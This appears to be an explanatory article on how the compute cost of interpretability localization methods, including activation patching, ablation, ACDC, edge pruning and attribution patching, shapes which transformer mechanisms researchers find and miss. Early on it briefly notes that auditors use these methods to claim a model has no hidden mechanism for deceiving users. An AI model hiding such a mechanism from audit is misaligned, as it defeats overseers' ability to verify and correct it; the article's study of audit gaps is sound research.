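# How the cost of localization methods shapes which model mechanisms researchers find

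## Locating a behaviour inside a model, and how the cost is counted

Localization is the attempt to find which internal parts of a trained neural network produce a particular behaviour, such as naming a capital city or refusing a request. It is a central task of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. In the basic experiment, a researcher changes one part, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. But a large language model has millions of such parts, or billions if each part is counted separately at every word of the input, and each one needs its own run. To use less compute, researchers mostly estimate the effect, divide the model into coarser parts, study a smaller model, or reuse a set of parts that somebody else has already trained.

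Each of these shortcuts makes some mechanisms easier to find than others. Researchers rarely re-examine a part that a shortcut scores as unimportant, so its mistakes tend to become gaps in what people know about the model. In basic research a gap may only delay a discovery, but it is more serious when an auditor relies on the same methods to say that a model has no hidden mechanism for, say, deceiving its users.

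### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, which it updates layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this list the residual stream and described it as a communication channel. The layers do all the processing, each taking its input from the stream and adding its output back. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next.

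Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers add to each token's stream. An attention head copies information from an earlier token's stream into a later token's stream. The heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs are summed. An MLP layer works on each token separately and consists of neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each neuron as a pair of weight sets. One set determines how strongly the neuron responds to the current stream, and the other determines what it adds in response.

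GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is popular in this field partly because it is so small. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) reports that the model has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, which makes 144 heads and 36,864 neurons in total.

A component, or node, is any internal part of a model whose effect someone measures. It can be a whole layer, an attention head or a neuron, or one of these at a single token position. Its activation is the value it takes on a given input.

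### Prompt pairs and causal effects

To measure an effect, researchers need a question with a numerical answer, and they usually get one from a prompt pair. The clean prompt shows the behaviour, and a matched corrupted prompt does not. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". In the corrupted version, Mary gives the bag, and the right completion is "John". The two prompts differ in one word, so any difference inside the model must come from that word. But the pair reveals nothing about what the prompts share, such as how the model recognises that a name should come next, as Nanda points out.

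The usual output score is the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured it over 100,000 sentences of this type, in a task the paper called indirect object identification. The mean was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

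The causal effect of a component is then the change in the score when a researcher overwrites that component's activation with its value from the other prompt and lets the later layers recompute. In the version that Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use in *AtP*, the corrupted value goes into the clean run:

effect(*n*) = score(clean prompt, with *n* set to its corrupted value) − score(clean prompt)

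Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and drops to 1.5 when the researcher overwrites one head. That head's effect is −2, so it evidently carried much of the information about who gave the bag. If the logit difference stays at 3.5, the effect is zero. This procedure is called activation patching, and researchers use its exact measurements to judge methods that need less compute.

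Kramár and colleagues average the effect over many prompt pairs and then take the absolute value of that average as the component's importance. Because they average first, a component that raises the score on half the pairs and lowers it equally on the other half gets an importance of zero, even if each effect is measured exactly.

### Circuits

Explaining a behaviour requires knowing how the important components connect, as well as which ones they are. Researchers therefore treat the model as a graph in which the nodes are components and each edge is a direct connection from one component's output to another's input. Every component adds to a stream that all later components draw on, so the graph has many edges. *MechRL* (2026) reports roughly 32,000 in GPT-2 small when the nodes are heads and MLP layers.

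A circuit is a subset of a model's components and edges that a researcher believes carries out the behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed one with 26 heads for the John and Mary task. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the researcher switches everything else off. Completeness is whether the circuit contains every path that can produce the behaviour, which researchers test by removing the circuit and seeing what the rest of the model can still do. If the model has a spare route to the same answer, a circuit containing only the main route will look perfectly faithful but be incomplete.

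### What a sweep costs

The natural unit of compute is the forward pass, one run of the model from input to output. A backward pass works back through the network from the output score to find the gradient for all activations at once, meaning how much the score would change for a tiny change in each one. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes.

One exact measurement takes one forward pass, for one component on one prompt pair. Nothing about head 3 settles the effect of head 4, and an effect on one sentence need not carry over to the next. An exact sweep therefore costs the number of components times the number of prompt pairs. Take 100 pairs of 15 tokens each, which is the length of the John and Mary sentence with a start-of-text marker, and run the sweep on GPT-2 small:

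| What the researcher patches | Components | Forward passes for 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Each MLP layer | 12 | 1,200 |
| Each attention head | 144 | 14,400 |
| Each head at each position | 2,160 | 216,000 |
| Each neuron | 36,864 | about 3.7 million |
| Each neuron at each position | 552,960 | about 55 million |

Attribution patching uses gradients to make a linear estimate of every component's effect at once. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, whether the components are heads or neurons. For the same 100 pairs, that is 200 forward and 100 backward passes, or about as much compute as 400 forward passes. On a GPU that does 1,000 of these short runs a second, the estimate takes under a second. Patching one component at a time takes about 15 seconds for the heads and over 15 hours for the neurons at each position.

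Fifteen hours is bearable for one behaviour in one very small model. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) observes that larger models have more edges to test and need more compute for each pass. The same holds for neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers of 28,672 neurons. That makes about 2.3 million neurons, 62 times as many as in GPT-2 small. Llama-3.1-70B also has over 500 times as many parameters, and the compute needed for a pass rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. An exact neuron sweep on the same prompts would therefore take something like 35,000 times as much compute.

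An exact sweep takes longer on longer prompts because each token position adds more nodes to test. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model from 2022. Even at ten runs a second, an exact sweep over that prompt would take more than eight years. The number of edges also grows with prompt length if each token position has its own edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports about 590,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B on the same task.

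Passes are a convenient unit because they do not depend on the hardware, but they do not directly measure running time or memory use. Researchers with a budget count GPU-hours, the running time multiplied by the number of processors. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) report that integrated gradients, a more careful method that takes the gradient at several points between the two activations, needs around 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more. Memory can also be the first limit researchers reach. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) compares several methods and finds that attribution patching applied to edges had the shortest running time but used an extremely large amount of memory.

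Some methods add a one-time training step meant to speed up later analyses. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a way of training a model further so that a behaviour's circuit shrinks. The median run took 2.95 hours on one A100 GPU, and exact patching of single edges was 3.6 times faster afterwards, so the training saves time overall only if researchers run many analyses.

### Which errors come to light

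Kramár and colleagues recommend estimating every component's effect, ranking the components by the estimate, and then patching them from the highest-ranked down to measure their effects exactly, a step they call verification. In the GPT-2 small example, a researcher might verify the top 1,000 of the 552,960 neuron positions on a given prompt pair.

If the estimate gives a useless neuron a high score (a false positive), the neuron lands in the top 1,000 and the researcher wastes one forward pass on an exact patch that shows no effect. An important neuron scored near zero (a false negative) ranks around 200,000th, so nobody patches it. The only sure way to find it is to patch every neuron, which the estimate was supposed to make unnecessary. For this reason Nanda holds that false negatives matter "way more" than false positives when the method is used to narrow a search.

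A published circuit may lack half of its mechanism even if every component in it has passed an exact test, and nothing in the results would show the gap. In practice, a large share of components goes unchecked. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) used a budget of 256 exact measurements per layer on the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B, which covers about 1% of its neurons.

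A researcher who wants a few components for steering a behaviour can tolerate false negatives, because the components they found still work. But false negatives undermine a claim that nothing else in the model produces the behaviour.

### What each saving can hide

Researchers can miss some components when they estimate effects from gradients instead of measuring them. A gradient describes how the score responds to small changes in the current activation. If the score barely responds to small changes but responds strongly to larger ones, the estimate will be near zero even though the true effect is large.

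Researchers can also save compute by patching larger components, which keeps every measurement exact. Patching neurons one by one takes over 3,000 times as much compute as patching the 12 MLP layers that contain them. But a layer's measured effect is the net effect of its neurons, so two groups that push the score in opposite directions can cancel out. Even when a layer does matter, 3,072 candidate neurons remain. Kramár and colleagues remark that patching large components on short prompts is popular in the literature and doesn't take a prohibitive amount of compute.

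Researchers who use too few prompts, or prompts that are too alike, can miss a mechanism that those prompts don't activate. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored the edges of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with over 79,000 of them, on the addition of two numbers. Sun did this separately for each of the 64 combinations of lengths from one to eight digits and compared the rankings. At a rank correlation threshold of 0.6, the 64 results fell into roughly five families. For example, sums with a longer first number formed a separate family from sums with a longer second number. The grouping depends on the threshold, and at 0.4 there is only one family. Still, a researcher who tested only sums of two equally long numbers would have described one variant and might well have called it the model's addition circuit.

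*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that a circuit can approximate the model well on average over a task's varied prompts but poorly on any individual prompt. It also warns that working on small models and hand-picked tasks may reward methods that fail in the settings that matter for safety. No method can find a mechanism in GPT-2 small if that mechanism exists only in large models.

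The remaining way to save compute is to reuse a sparse dictionary, which is a trained set of directions used to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units to study. The main kinds of dictionary are sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Training one takes a lot of compute, but anyone can then use it to study any behaviour of that model. But if the dictionary has no feature for a concept, a search over its features cannot find that concept, even if the patching is exact.

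Researchers often combine these shortcuts. They may well use a gradient estimate, over the features of a dictionary someone else trained, on a few dozen similar prompts. A mechanism that any one of these choices excludes will not appear in the result.

Even the exact sweep is incomplete, because it changes one component at a time and the effects of components need not add up. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka attribution* that a complete causal account of *n* components would take 2^*n* forward passes, one for every subset. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that number has 44 digits. Testing only pairs would still mean 10,296 tests for the heads and about 679 million for the neurons, on each prompt. Researchers therefore test components singly, which can miss two kinds of mechanism however precise the measurements are. A redundant mechanism has two or more paths that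 can each produce the behaviour alone, so removing one changes little. A distributed mechanism has many components that each add a small part of the effect, so no single one stands out. Wang and colleagues found redundancy in GPT-2 small, where some heads took over copying the right name only after the researchers had switched off the heads that normally do it.

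## Exact interventions: activation patching, ablation sweeps and circuit search

An exact method reruns the model after every change, so it measures the effect of that change without approximation error. But the researcher still has to decide what to replace a component's activation with, which prompts to compare and how to score the output. Different decisions produce different lists of important components, even for the same model and task. A faster, approximate method depends on the same decisions, and any error in its estimates adds to the differences they cause.

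### Activation patching step by step

Take the John and Mary pair again. A sweep in the style of Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, goes like this:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save (cache) every component's activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the score.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with its saved clean value and let the later layers recompute.
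4. Compare the new score with the score from step 2.

A sweep needs the first two runs only once and repeats step 3 for each component. Patching each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small therefore takes 146 forward passes per prompt pair.

This is denoising, because clean activations go into a corrupted run. Researchers usually express the result as the share of the lost performance that comes back:

restored(*n*) = [score(corrupted prompt, with *n* set to its clean value) − score(corrupted prompt)] / [score(clean prompt) − score(corrupted prompt)]

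Suppose the logit difference for "Mary" over "John" is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one. Restoring one head closes half of this gap if it raises the difference from −3.5 to 0.

Noising, which Kramár and colleagues use, puts corrupted activations into a clean run. It tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising tests whether the component's clean activation is enough to restore the behaviour while everything else stays corrupted.

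Noising and denoising can give different results. If a model needs the right information in both of two heads to answer correctly, corrupting either head destroys the answer, so noising gives both large effects. Restoring only one head doesn't recover the answer, so denoising scores both near zero. If either head is enough alone, the pattern reverses and noising misses them. Sweeping in only one direction halves the compute, but it can miss the heads in one of these two cases.

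### Ablation is patching with another value

To ablate a component, a researcher performs the same operation but takes the replacement value from somewhere other than a matched prompt. The usual choices remove different things:

| Ablation | Replacement value | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Everything the component writes, including any part that never varies |
| Mean | The average activation over the task's prompts | Whatever varies from prompt to prompt |
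| Resample | The activation from another, randomly drawn task prompt | Whatever varies, while adding information about the wrong prompt |
| Counterfactual | The activation from the matched corrupted prompt | Only what differs between the two prompts |
| Optimal | The constant that best preserves the full model's output | Whatever varies, with as little disturbance as a constant allows |

Counterfactual ablation is another name for noising. Zero and mean ablation can give very different results. Suppose a head writes the same "a name comes next" signal on every John and Mary sentence. Zero ablation deletes the signal and may show a large effect. Mean ablation replaces the signal with its average, which is the same signal, so it shows no effect.

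Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two reasons why the output gets worse after an ablation. One is deletion, the loss of the information that the component supplied to later layers. Only this part of the effect measures what the component contributed. The other is spoofing, in which the replacement value gives later layers wrong information. They may process the prompt as if it were a different one, or the value may be inconsistent with the outputs of other components, producing a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

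Optimal ablation is their attempt to keep spoofing to a minimum. For each component they look for the constant *a*\* that keeps the ablated model as close as possible to the original:

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of loss(model with *n* set to *a*, full model) over the task's prompts

No formula gives this constant, so finding it requires gradient descent, starting from the mean. Each component needs its own small training run instead of one forward pass per prompt.

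They also prove that no replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage than the optimal constant. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, and resampling amounts to drawing a constant at random. Any extra damage these replacements cause must come from spoofing, since the optimal constant carries no more information about the prompt than they do.

Li and Janson measured this extra damage for every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. For the median component, the optimal-ablation effect was 33% of the mean-ablation effect, 18% of the resample-ablation effect and 11% of the zero-ablation effect. So for a typical component, nearly nine-tenths of the zero-ablation effect came from disrupting later layers.

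Some effects were inflated more than others, which changed how components ranked. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which they regard as the best of the older measures where good prompt pairs exist. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and only 0.59 for zero ablation. A researcher who chose components by zero ablation would therefore study a rather different set from one who used counterfactual ablation.

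Unnatural activations can hide effects as well as create them. One experiment on factual recall adds random noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" and checks which components can restore the answer "Paris". Li and Janson repeated it on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, with an optimal constant in place of the noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a maximum of 20.2% under noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery fell from 7.0% under noise to 1.7% with the constant. Noise had apparently halved the measured effect of the important layers and given the unimportant ones a small false effect. Nobody knows the layers' true importance in this model, though, so the larger contrast between them isn't necessarily more accurate.

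Zero ablation sometimes works better than substituting corrupted activations. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) tested a search algorithm on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were certain. The algorithm found both circuits perfectly with zeros and did poorly with corrupted activations. Corrupted activations worked better on the John and Mary task, where the search with zeros did barely better than chance at picking out the edges that human researchers had identified.

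### The same task, different heads

Zhang and Nanda measured how much such choices matter. They compared two ways of corrupting the prompt. Token replacement replaces a key word with a similar one, such as the second "John" with "Mary". Gaussian noise leaves the words unchanged and adds large random numbers to the model's representation of the key word. They also varied the score, using the logit difference, the probability of the right answer, and KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over next tokens has moved.

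For the John and Mary task they patched each head of GPT-2 small on 500 prompts, always in the denoising direction. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. They then checked the detections against the main groups of heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand. With probability as the score, the results were:

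| Heads in the known circuit | What they do | Found with token replacement | Found with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Copy the right name to the output | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate-token heads | Detect that a name has occurred before | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the right name | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
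| Induction heads | Help to detect the repetition | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each sweep found six of the 13 heads, but the two sets differed. Every head they found was in the known circuit, so a researcher who ran only one sweep would have seen nothing wrong with the result. The missed heads include the name movers, which write the answer.

Gaussian noise also made an extra head in layer 0 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. This head normally attends from the second "John" back to the first, but largely stopped doing so under noise. The name movers direct 58% of their attention to "Mary" on clean prompts. After token replacement they still work but attend to the other name, whereas under noise they split their attention, with 26% on "Mary" and 21% on "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the full logit difference after token replacement, but only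 about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occurred in training, which is very close to what Li and Janson call spoofing. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever suitable word pairs exist.

Scoring by probability also missed one of the two negative name movers, which are heads that suppress "Mary". Token replacement had already lowered the probability of "Mary" to 0.03, so a head could lower it by at most another 0.03. The detection threshold was a drop of 0.027, and the missed head produced a drop of 0.022. The logit difference has no lower limit, and it detected both heads. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005 and neither negative head was detectable by probability.

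The choice of which word to corrupt mattered just as much. Corrupting the second "John" traces the information about which name repeats, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" traces the names themselves. With the latter, nearly every combination of method and score found all three name movers. More compute per run would not have fixed the original sweep, because it needed a second set of prompts, which doubles the compute.

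### Patching connections

A researcher measures a single edge by changing only what one component receives from another. This is possible because a component's input is the sum of all earlier components' outputs. To patch the edge from head *j* to head *i*, the researcher subtracts *j*'s clean output from *i*'s input and adds *j*'s corrupted output, while every other component still receives *j*'s clean output.

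Path patching extends this to whole routes, so that the corrupted value travels only along a chosen sequence of edges. Wang and colleagues used it for the John and Mary circuit, and Zhang and Nanda conclude from their own incomplete sweeps that finding the whole circuit required both path patching and a lot of manual inspection. The number of possible routes grows rapidly with depth, so researchers choose which ones to test, typically starting at the output and working backwards, and can miss routes they don't think to test.

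Conmy and colleagues automated this backward search in an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the full graph and visits the components from the output back to the input. At each component it tries every incoming edge in turn:

- Replace the value on that edge with its corrupted value, leaving all earlier deletions in place.
- Measure how much further the output distribution moves from the full model's, in KL divergence.
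- If the increase is below a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.

ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges on a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Earlier manual work had identified all 68.

The search is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a deletion. If either of two edges is enough for the behaviour, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first, and the other then looks essential. The user picks the order of testing, and Conmy and colleagues report one case where it changed the result. The threshold also applies to each deletion separately, so ACDC can delete a thousand edges that each matter slightly less than τ, even if they matter a great deal together.

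ACDC also has trouble finding components that work against the right answer. When the search objective is to keep the logit difference high, removing a negative name mover head counts as an improvement, and ACDC never recovered these heads. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds, which let many more edges into the circuit.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much ACDC's circuits vary when the task stays the same. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and the five conditions differed in how common the tokens were in the training data. Three runs per condition in each of five Pythia models (open models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) gave 75 circuits. Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different edges, but edges found for only one group of tokens also improved performance on the others,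 which is evidence against specialisation. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Repeated runs on the same group of tokens also kept different edges. ACDC seems to return one of many subgraphs that do the same job, so an edge's absence from its output is weak evidence that the model does not use it.

ACDC also needs a forward pass for every edge on every prompt. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports that a search on GPT-2 small with one H100 GPU took 5.2 hours with 200 examples and 11.3 hours with 400. CodeLlama-13B, a programming model from Meta, has about 120 times as many edges, and each pass takes roughly 100 times as much compute. If the search time grows in proportion to both, a search with 200 examples would take around seven years on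 one GPU.

### Learning which edges to keep

Bhaskar and colleagues avoid testing edges one by one by training a mask over all of them together. Each edge from *j* to *i* gets a number *z* between 0 and 1, which mixes the clean and corrupted values on that edge:

value on the edge = *z* × (clean output of *j*) + (1 − *z*) × (corrupted output of *j*)

With every *z* at 1, this is the ordinary model. The model's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the mask, balancing closeness to the full model's output against a penalty that pushes edges towards 0. After training, a cut-off sets every *z* to 0 or 1, and the edges at 1 form the circuit. Because all the mask values change together, training can account for interactions between edges that testing one edge at a time would miss.

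Edge Pruning's compute depends on the number of training steps and hardly at all on the number of examples. On GPT-2 small, it took 46 minutes with 200 examples and 51 minutes with 100,000. But it needs a lot of memory. A normal transformer keeps one running sum per token, while in Edge Pruning each component receives a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store all of those outputs separately. Each run on CodeLlama-13B used 32 H100 GPUs for about 35 hours, or about 1,100 GPU-hours. That is far less than ACDC would need, but it is still a lot of compute for one circuit on one task.

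The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True", once with a written instruction and once with worked examples. The two circuits had 1,041 and 1,464 edges out of 3.9 million, and their accuracy was within three percentage points of the full model's. However, one circuit gave the same answer as the full model only 90% of the time and the other 91%. The circuits were so large that Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a small region.

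The objective's penalty on edges removes backup paths, which the model uses only when the main path fails, because they add edges without improving the match. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that circuit-finding methods may miss such paths. They also ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small from 12 random starting points per task. The circuits were about equally faithful each time, but any two typically shared only 50% to 70% of their combined edges.

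The replacement value also affects how complete a circuit appears. Li and Janson trained masks on the John and Mary task and compared the resulting circuits with the one found by hand. When they ablated everything outside the circuit with mean, resample or counterfactual values, they found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less error than the manual one, which makes the manual circuit look badly incomplete. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error. Mask training makes this comparison possible because the constants can be learned along with the mask, whereas ACDC would have to find new constants for every candidate circuit.

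### Patching in blocks

Researchers can also reduce the number of runs by patching components in groups. Kramár and colleagues describe a simple version called Blocks, which shuffles the components into groups of equal size, patches each group as a whole, and then tests the members of the high-scoring groups individually. In GPT-2 small, the 552,960 neuron positions of a 15-token prompt would make about 2,350 blocks of 235. If ten blocks score high, testing their members takes another 2,350 runs, so the whole search needs under 1% of the runs in a full sweep. A hierarchical version nests small blocks inside larger ones and splits the most promising block at each step.

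Every run is still exact, but the researcher assumes that a block's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects. Opposing effects can cancel in a block, just as they can in a layer. If one neuron raises the logit difference by 2 and another lowers it by 2, the search never splits their block. In GPT-2 small, a block with one name mover head and one negative name mover head could look less important than either head does alone. Repeating a sweep over whole layers doesn't help, since a layer is always the same group of components.

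Drawing the groups afresh each time does help. In a method that Kramár and colleagues call subsampling, each run patches a random subset of components on a random prompt pair, and the estimate for a component is

estimate(*n*) = average effect of the subsets that include *n* − average effect of the subsets that do not

The two opposing neurons now often land in different subsets, so many runs can separate their effects. Subsampling also works better with large sets of prompts, since it averages over them as it goes. But it still assumes that effects are additive. Kramár and colleagues show that, if components interact in pairs, the expected error for a component is the sum of its interactions multiplied by the probability of including each component in a subset. Smaller subsets reduce this error but require more runs to give a stable average.

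In real models, the effect of patching several components together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda patched windows of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and compared the joint effect with the sum of the single-layer effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak joint effect was 1.4, 1.75 and 1.6 times the peak of the sums, respectively. They suggest that the layers may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone, or that patching a whole window may prevent corrupted information from re-entering between layers. A researcher who finds that a group of components has a large effect may therefore find little effect when testing each one separately.

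### What an exact effect establishes

When a researcher reports that patching a head lowers the logit difference by 2, the claim covers only the effect of changing that head alone, with those prompts, that replacement value and that score. This is good evidence that the head takes part in the behaviour. Finding no effect is much weaker evidence that a head is uninvolved, because the head may carry information that both prompts share, or later components may have made up for the change (self-repair). Kramár and colleagues also noticed components that respond only to one particular name. Such a component can matter a great deal on a few prompts and still have a negligible average effect.

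A large patching effect doesn't show where the model computes the information. Suppose several early neurons detect that the prompt asks for a reply in French, and one later head collects their signals and passes them on. Patching the head has a large effect because all of those signals pass through it, while patching any one neuron has a small effect. A sweep would rank the head first even though it only relays what the neurons detected.

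Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, address this by swapping weights instead of activations. They take a base model and a version of it that further training has made better at following instructions, and give both the same prompt. Then they copy one component's weights from the trained model into the base model and measure how much of the difference between the two models this makes up:

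restored(*c*) = [score(base model with *c*'s trained weights) − score(base model)] / [score(trained model) − score(base model)]

The score is the similarity between the model's internal state at a chosen layer and a direction that represents following the instruction. This direction is the average difference in that state between prompts with the instruction and the same prompts without it. If one component's new weights are enough to restore the state, the trained ability is at least partly stored in that component.

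Sun and colleagues combined this with activation patching. They found that the components whose weights restored the state were mostly in early layers. Attention heads in the middle layers gathered and routed the signal, and later components turned it into text.

Weight patching needs a suitable pair of models and can only locate what the extra training changed. A component whose weights stayed the same gets an effect of exactly zero, even if the ability depends on it. Weights that did change but work only together with other changes will show little effect when copied alone. The method also takes a lot of compute, because each component needs its own modified model and its own runs. Sun and colleagues consider an exact sweep over all neurons too compute-intensive, so they rank neurons with a gradient-based estimate and use exact weight patching for heads and for checking the top candidates.

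## Attribution patching: a linear estimate of every effect at once

An exact sweep needs a separate run for each component because the effect of overwriting an activation has to pass through all the later layers. Attribution patching (AtP) avoids those runs. One backward pass gives the slope of the output score with respect to every activation in the model, and AtP multiplies each slope by the difference between the activation's clean and corrupted values. The product equals the patching effect if the score changes linearly between those two values, but it can be badly wrong otherwise.

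### Slope times distance

Take a component *n* whose activation is *a* on the clean prompt and *a*′ on the corrupted one. Write *f*(*a*) for the score as a function of that one activation, with the prompt fixed and the later layers recomputed. Noising has the exact effect *f*(*a*′) − *f*(*a*). A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve *f* with its tangent at the clean value:

*f*(*a*′) ≈ *f*(*a*) + (*a*′ − *a*) · *f*′(*a*)

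Subtracting *f*(*a*) from both sides gives the AtP estimate:

estimate(*n*) = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · (gradient of the score at the clean activation)

An activation is usually a list of numbers, so the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Suppose a head's output has three entries, which change by 0.2, −0.1 and 0 between the prompts, and their gradients are −5, 2 and 7. The estimate is −1.0 − 0.2 + 0 = −1.2, so patching this head should lower the logit difference by about 1.2. The third entry adds nothing despite its large gradient, because it is the same on both prompts.

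One backward pass is enough for all components because of how backpropagation works. It starts at the score and applies the chain rule backwards, layer by layer. Training uses it to get gradients for the weights, but the algorithm has to compute gradients for the activations along the way. All of these gradients describe the same unaltered clean run, so the gradient for one head is valid whether or not anybody also wants the gradient for another. The whole procedure is:

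1. Run the clean prompt and save every activation.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and save every activation.
3. Run one backward pass from the clean score and save the gradient for every activation.
4. For each component, multiply the activation difference by the gradient and add up the entries.

Step 4 is arithmetic on saved numbers and takes almost no compute. Nanda calculates that patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, while AtP takes the compute of about four. This is a 30,000-fold speed-up.

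Nanda developed the technique with colleagues at Anthropic and later described it in a blog post. The version in the post takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt, so it estimates denoising effects. Others had already used similar formulas to decide which parts of a network to prune. Nanda recommends using AtP for exploration, to form hypotheses that slower methods can then test. By 2026, Zhang and Wang were calling it a standard localization tool, used in automated circuit discovery and to trace circuits through dictionary features.

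Nanda compared the estimates with exact patching on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were close for head outputs, for the parts inside heads, and for whole layers other than the first MLP layer, but poor for that MLP layer and for the residual stream as a whole. A linear estimate is most accurate for small changes, and replacing the entire residual stream is a large change. The first MLP layer seems to act as an extension of the model's word representations, and because words are discrete, there is little reason to expect a smooth path from "John" to "Mary".

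Layer normalisation also makes the estimate less accurate for large patches. The model rescales the stream to a standard length before each layer, so lengthening the stream without changing its direction has no effect on the layer's input, and the gradient in that direction is zero. This hardly affects the estimate for a small patch, which usually points in a different direction from the stream, but it can make the estimate for the full stream badly wrong. Nanda suggests treating the scaling factor as a constant. Kramár and colleagues analysed the geometry of a simplified case and found that this generally helps when the clean and corrupted streams are more than 60 degrees apart, but often makes the estimate worse when they are closer.

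### From components to edges

The same calculation works for edges, as Nanda's post already sketched. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned it into a circuit-finding method called edge attribution patching. For an edge from component *j* to a later component *i*, the estimate is

estimate(*j* → *i*) = (corrupted output of *j* − clean output of *j*) · (gradient of the score with respect to *i*'s input)

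The input of *i* is a sum of earlier outputs, so a small change in any one of them changes the sum by the same amount. The gradient with respect to that input can therefore be used for every edge that enters *i*, and a single backward pass still gives the gradients for the whole graph. But each pair of components needs a separate dot product, and the compute for these is no longer negligible. Kramár and colleagues calculate that on Pythia-2.8B, the dot products take more compute than obtaining the activation differences and gradients, even if each MLP layer counts as one component.

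Syed and colleagues average the scores over a set of prompt pairs, rank the edges by absolute score and keep as many of the top edges as they want in the circuit. Ranking by absolute score lets the method keep components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name mover heads that ACDC discards when it is set to keep the logit difference high. Edges from those heads mostly had positive scores on the John and Mary task.

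"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" compares edge attribution patching with ACDC on three tasks for which researchers had already proposed circuits. Edge attribution patching separated the circuit's edges from the rest better on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. Edge attribution patching did this well even though it is an approximation and needs only three passes per prompt pair, while ACDC needs one pass per edge.

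Attribution patching can agree with the human circuits even when its estimates are far off in size, because the comparison depends only on whether the right edges rank above the others. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, Syed and colleagues plotted the estimates against exact edge patching and found an *R*² of only 0.27, with estimates about twice as large as the true effects on average. Some of the worst errors came from edges that start at the word and position representations. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the human circuits are also imperfect, and a method that agrees with them may share their gaps.

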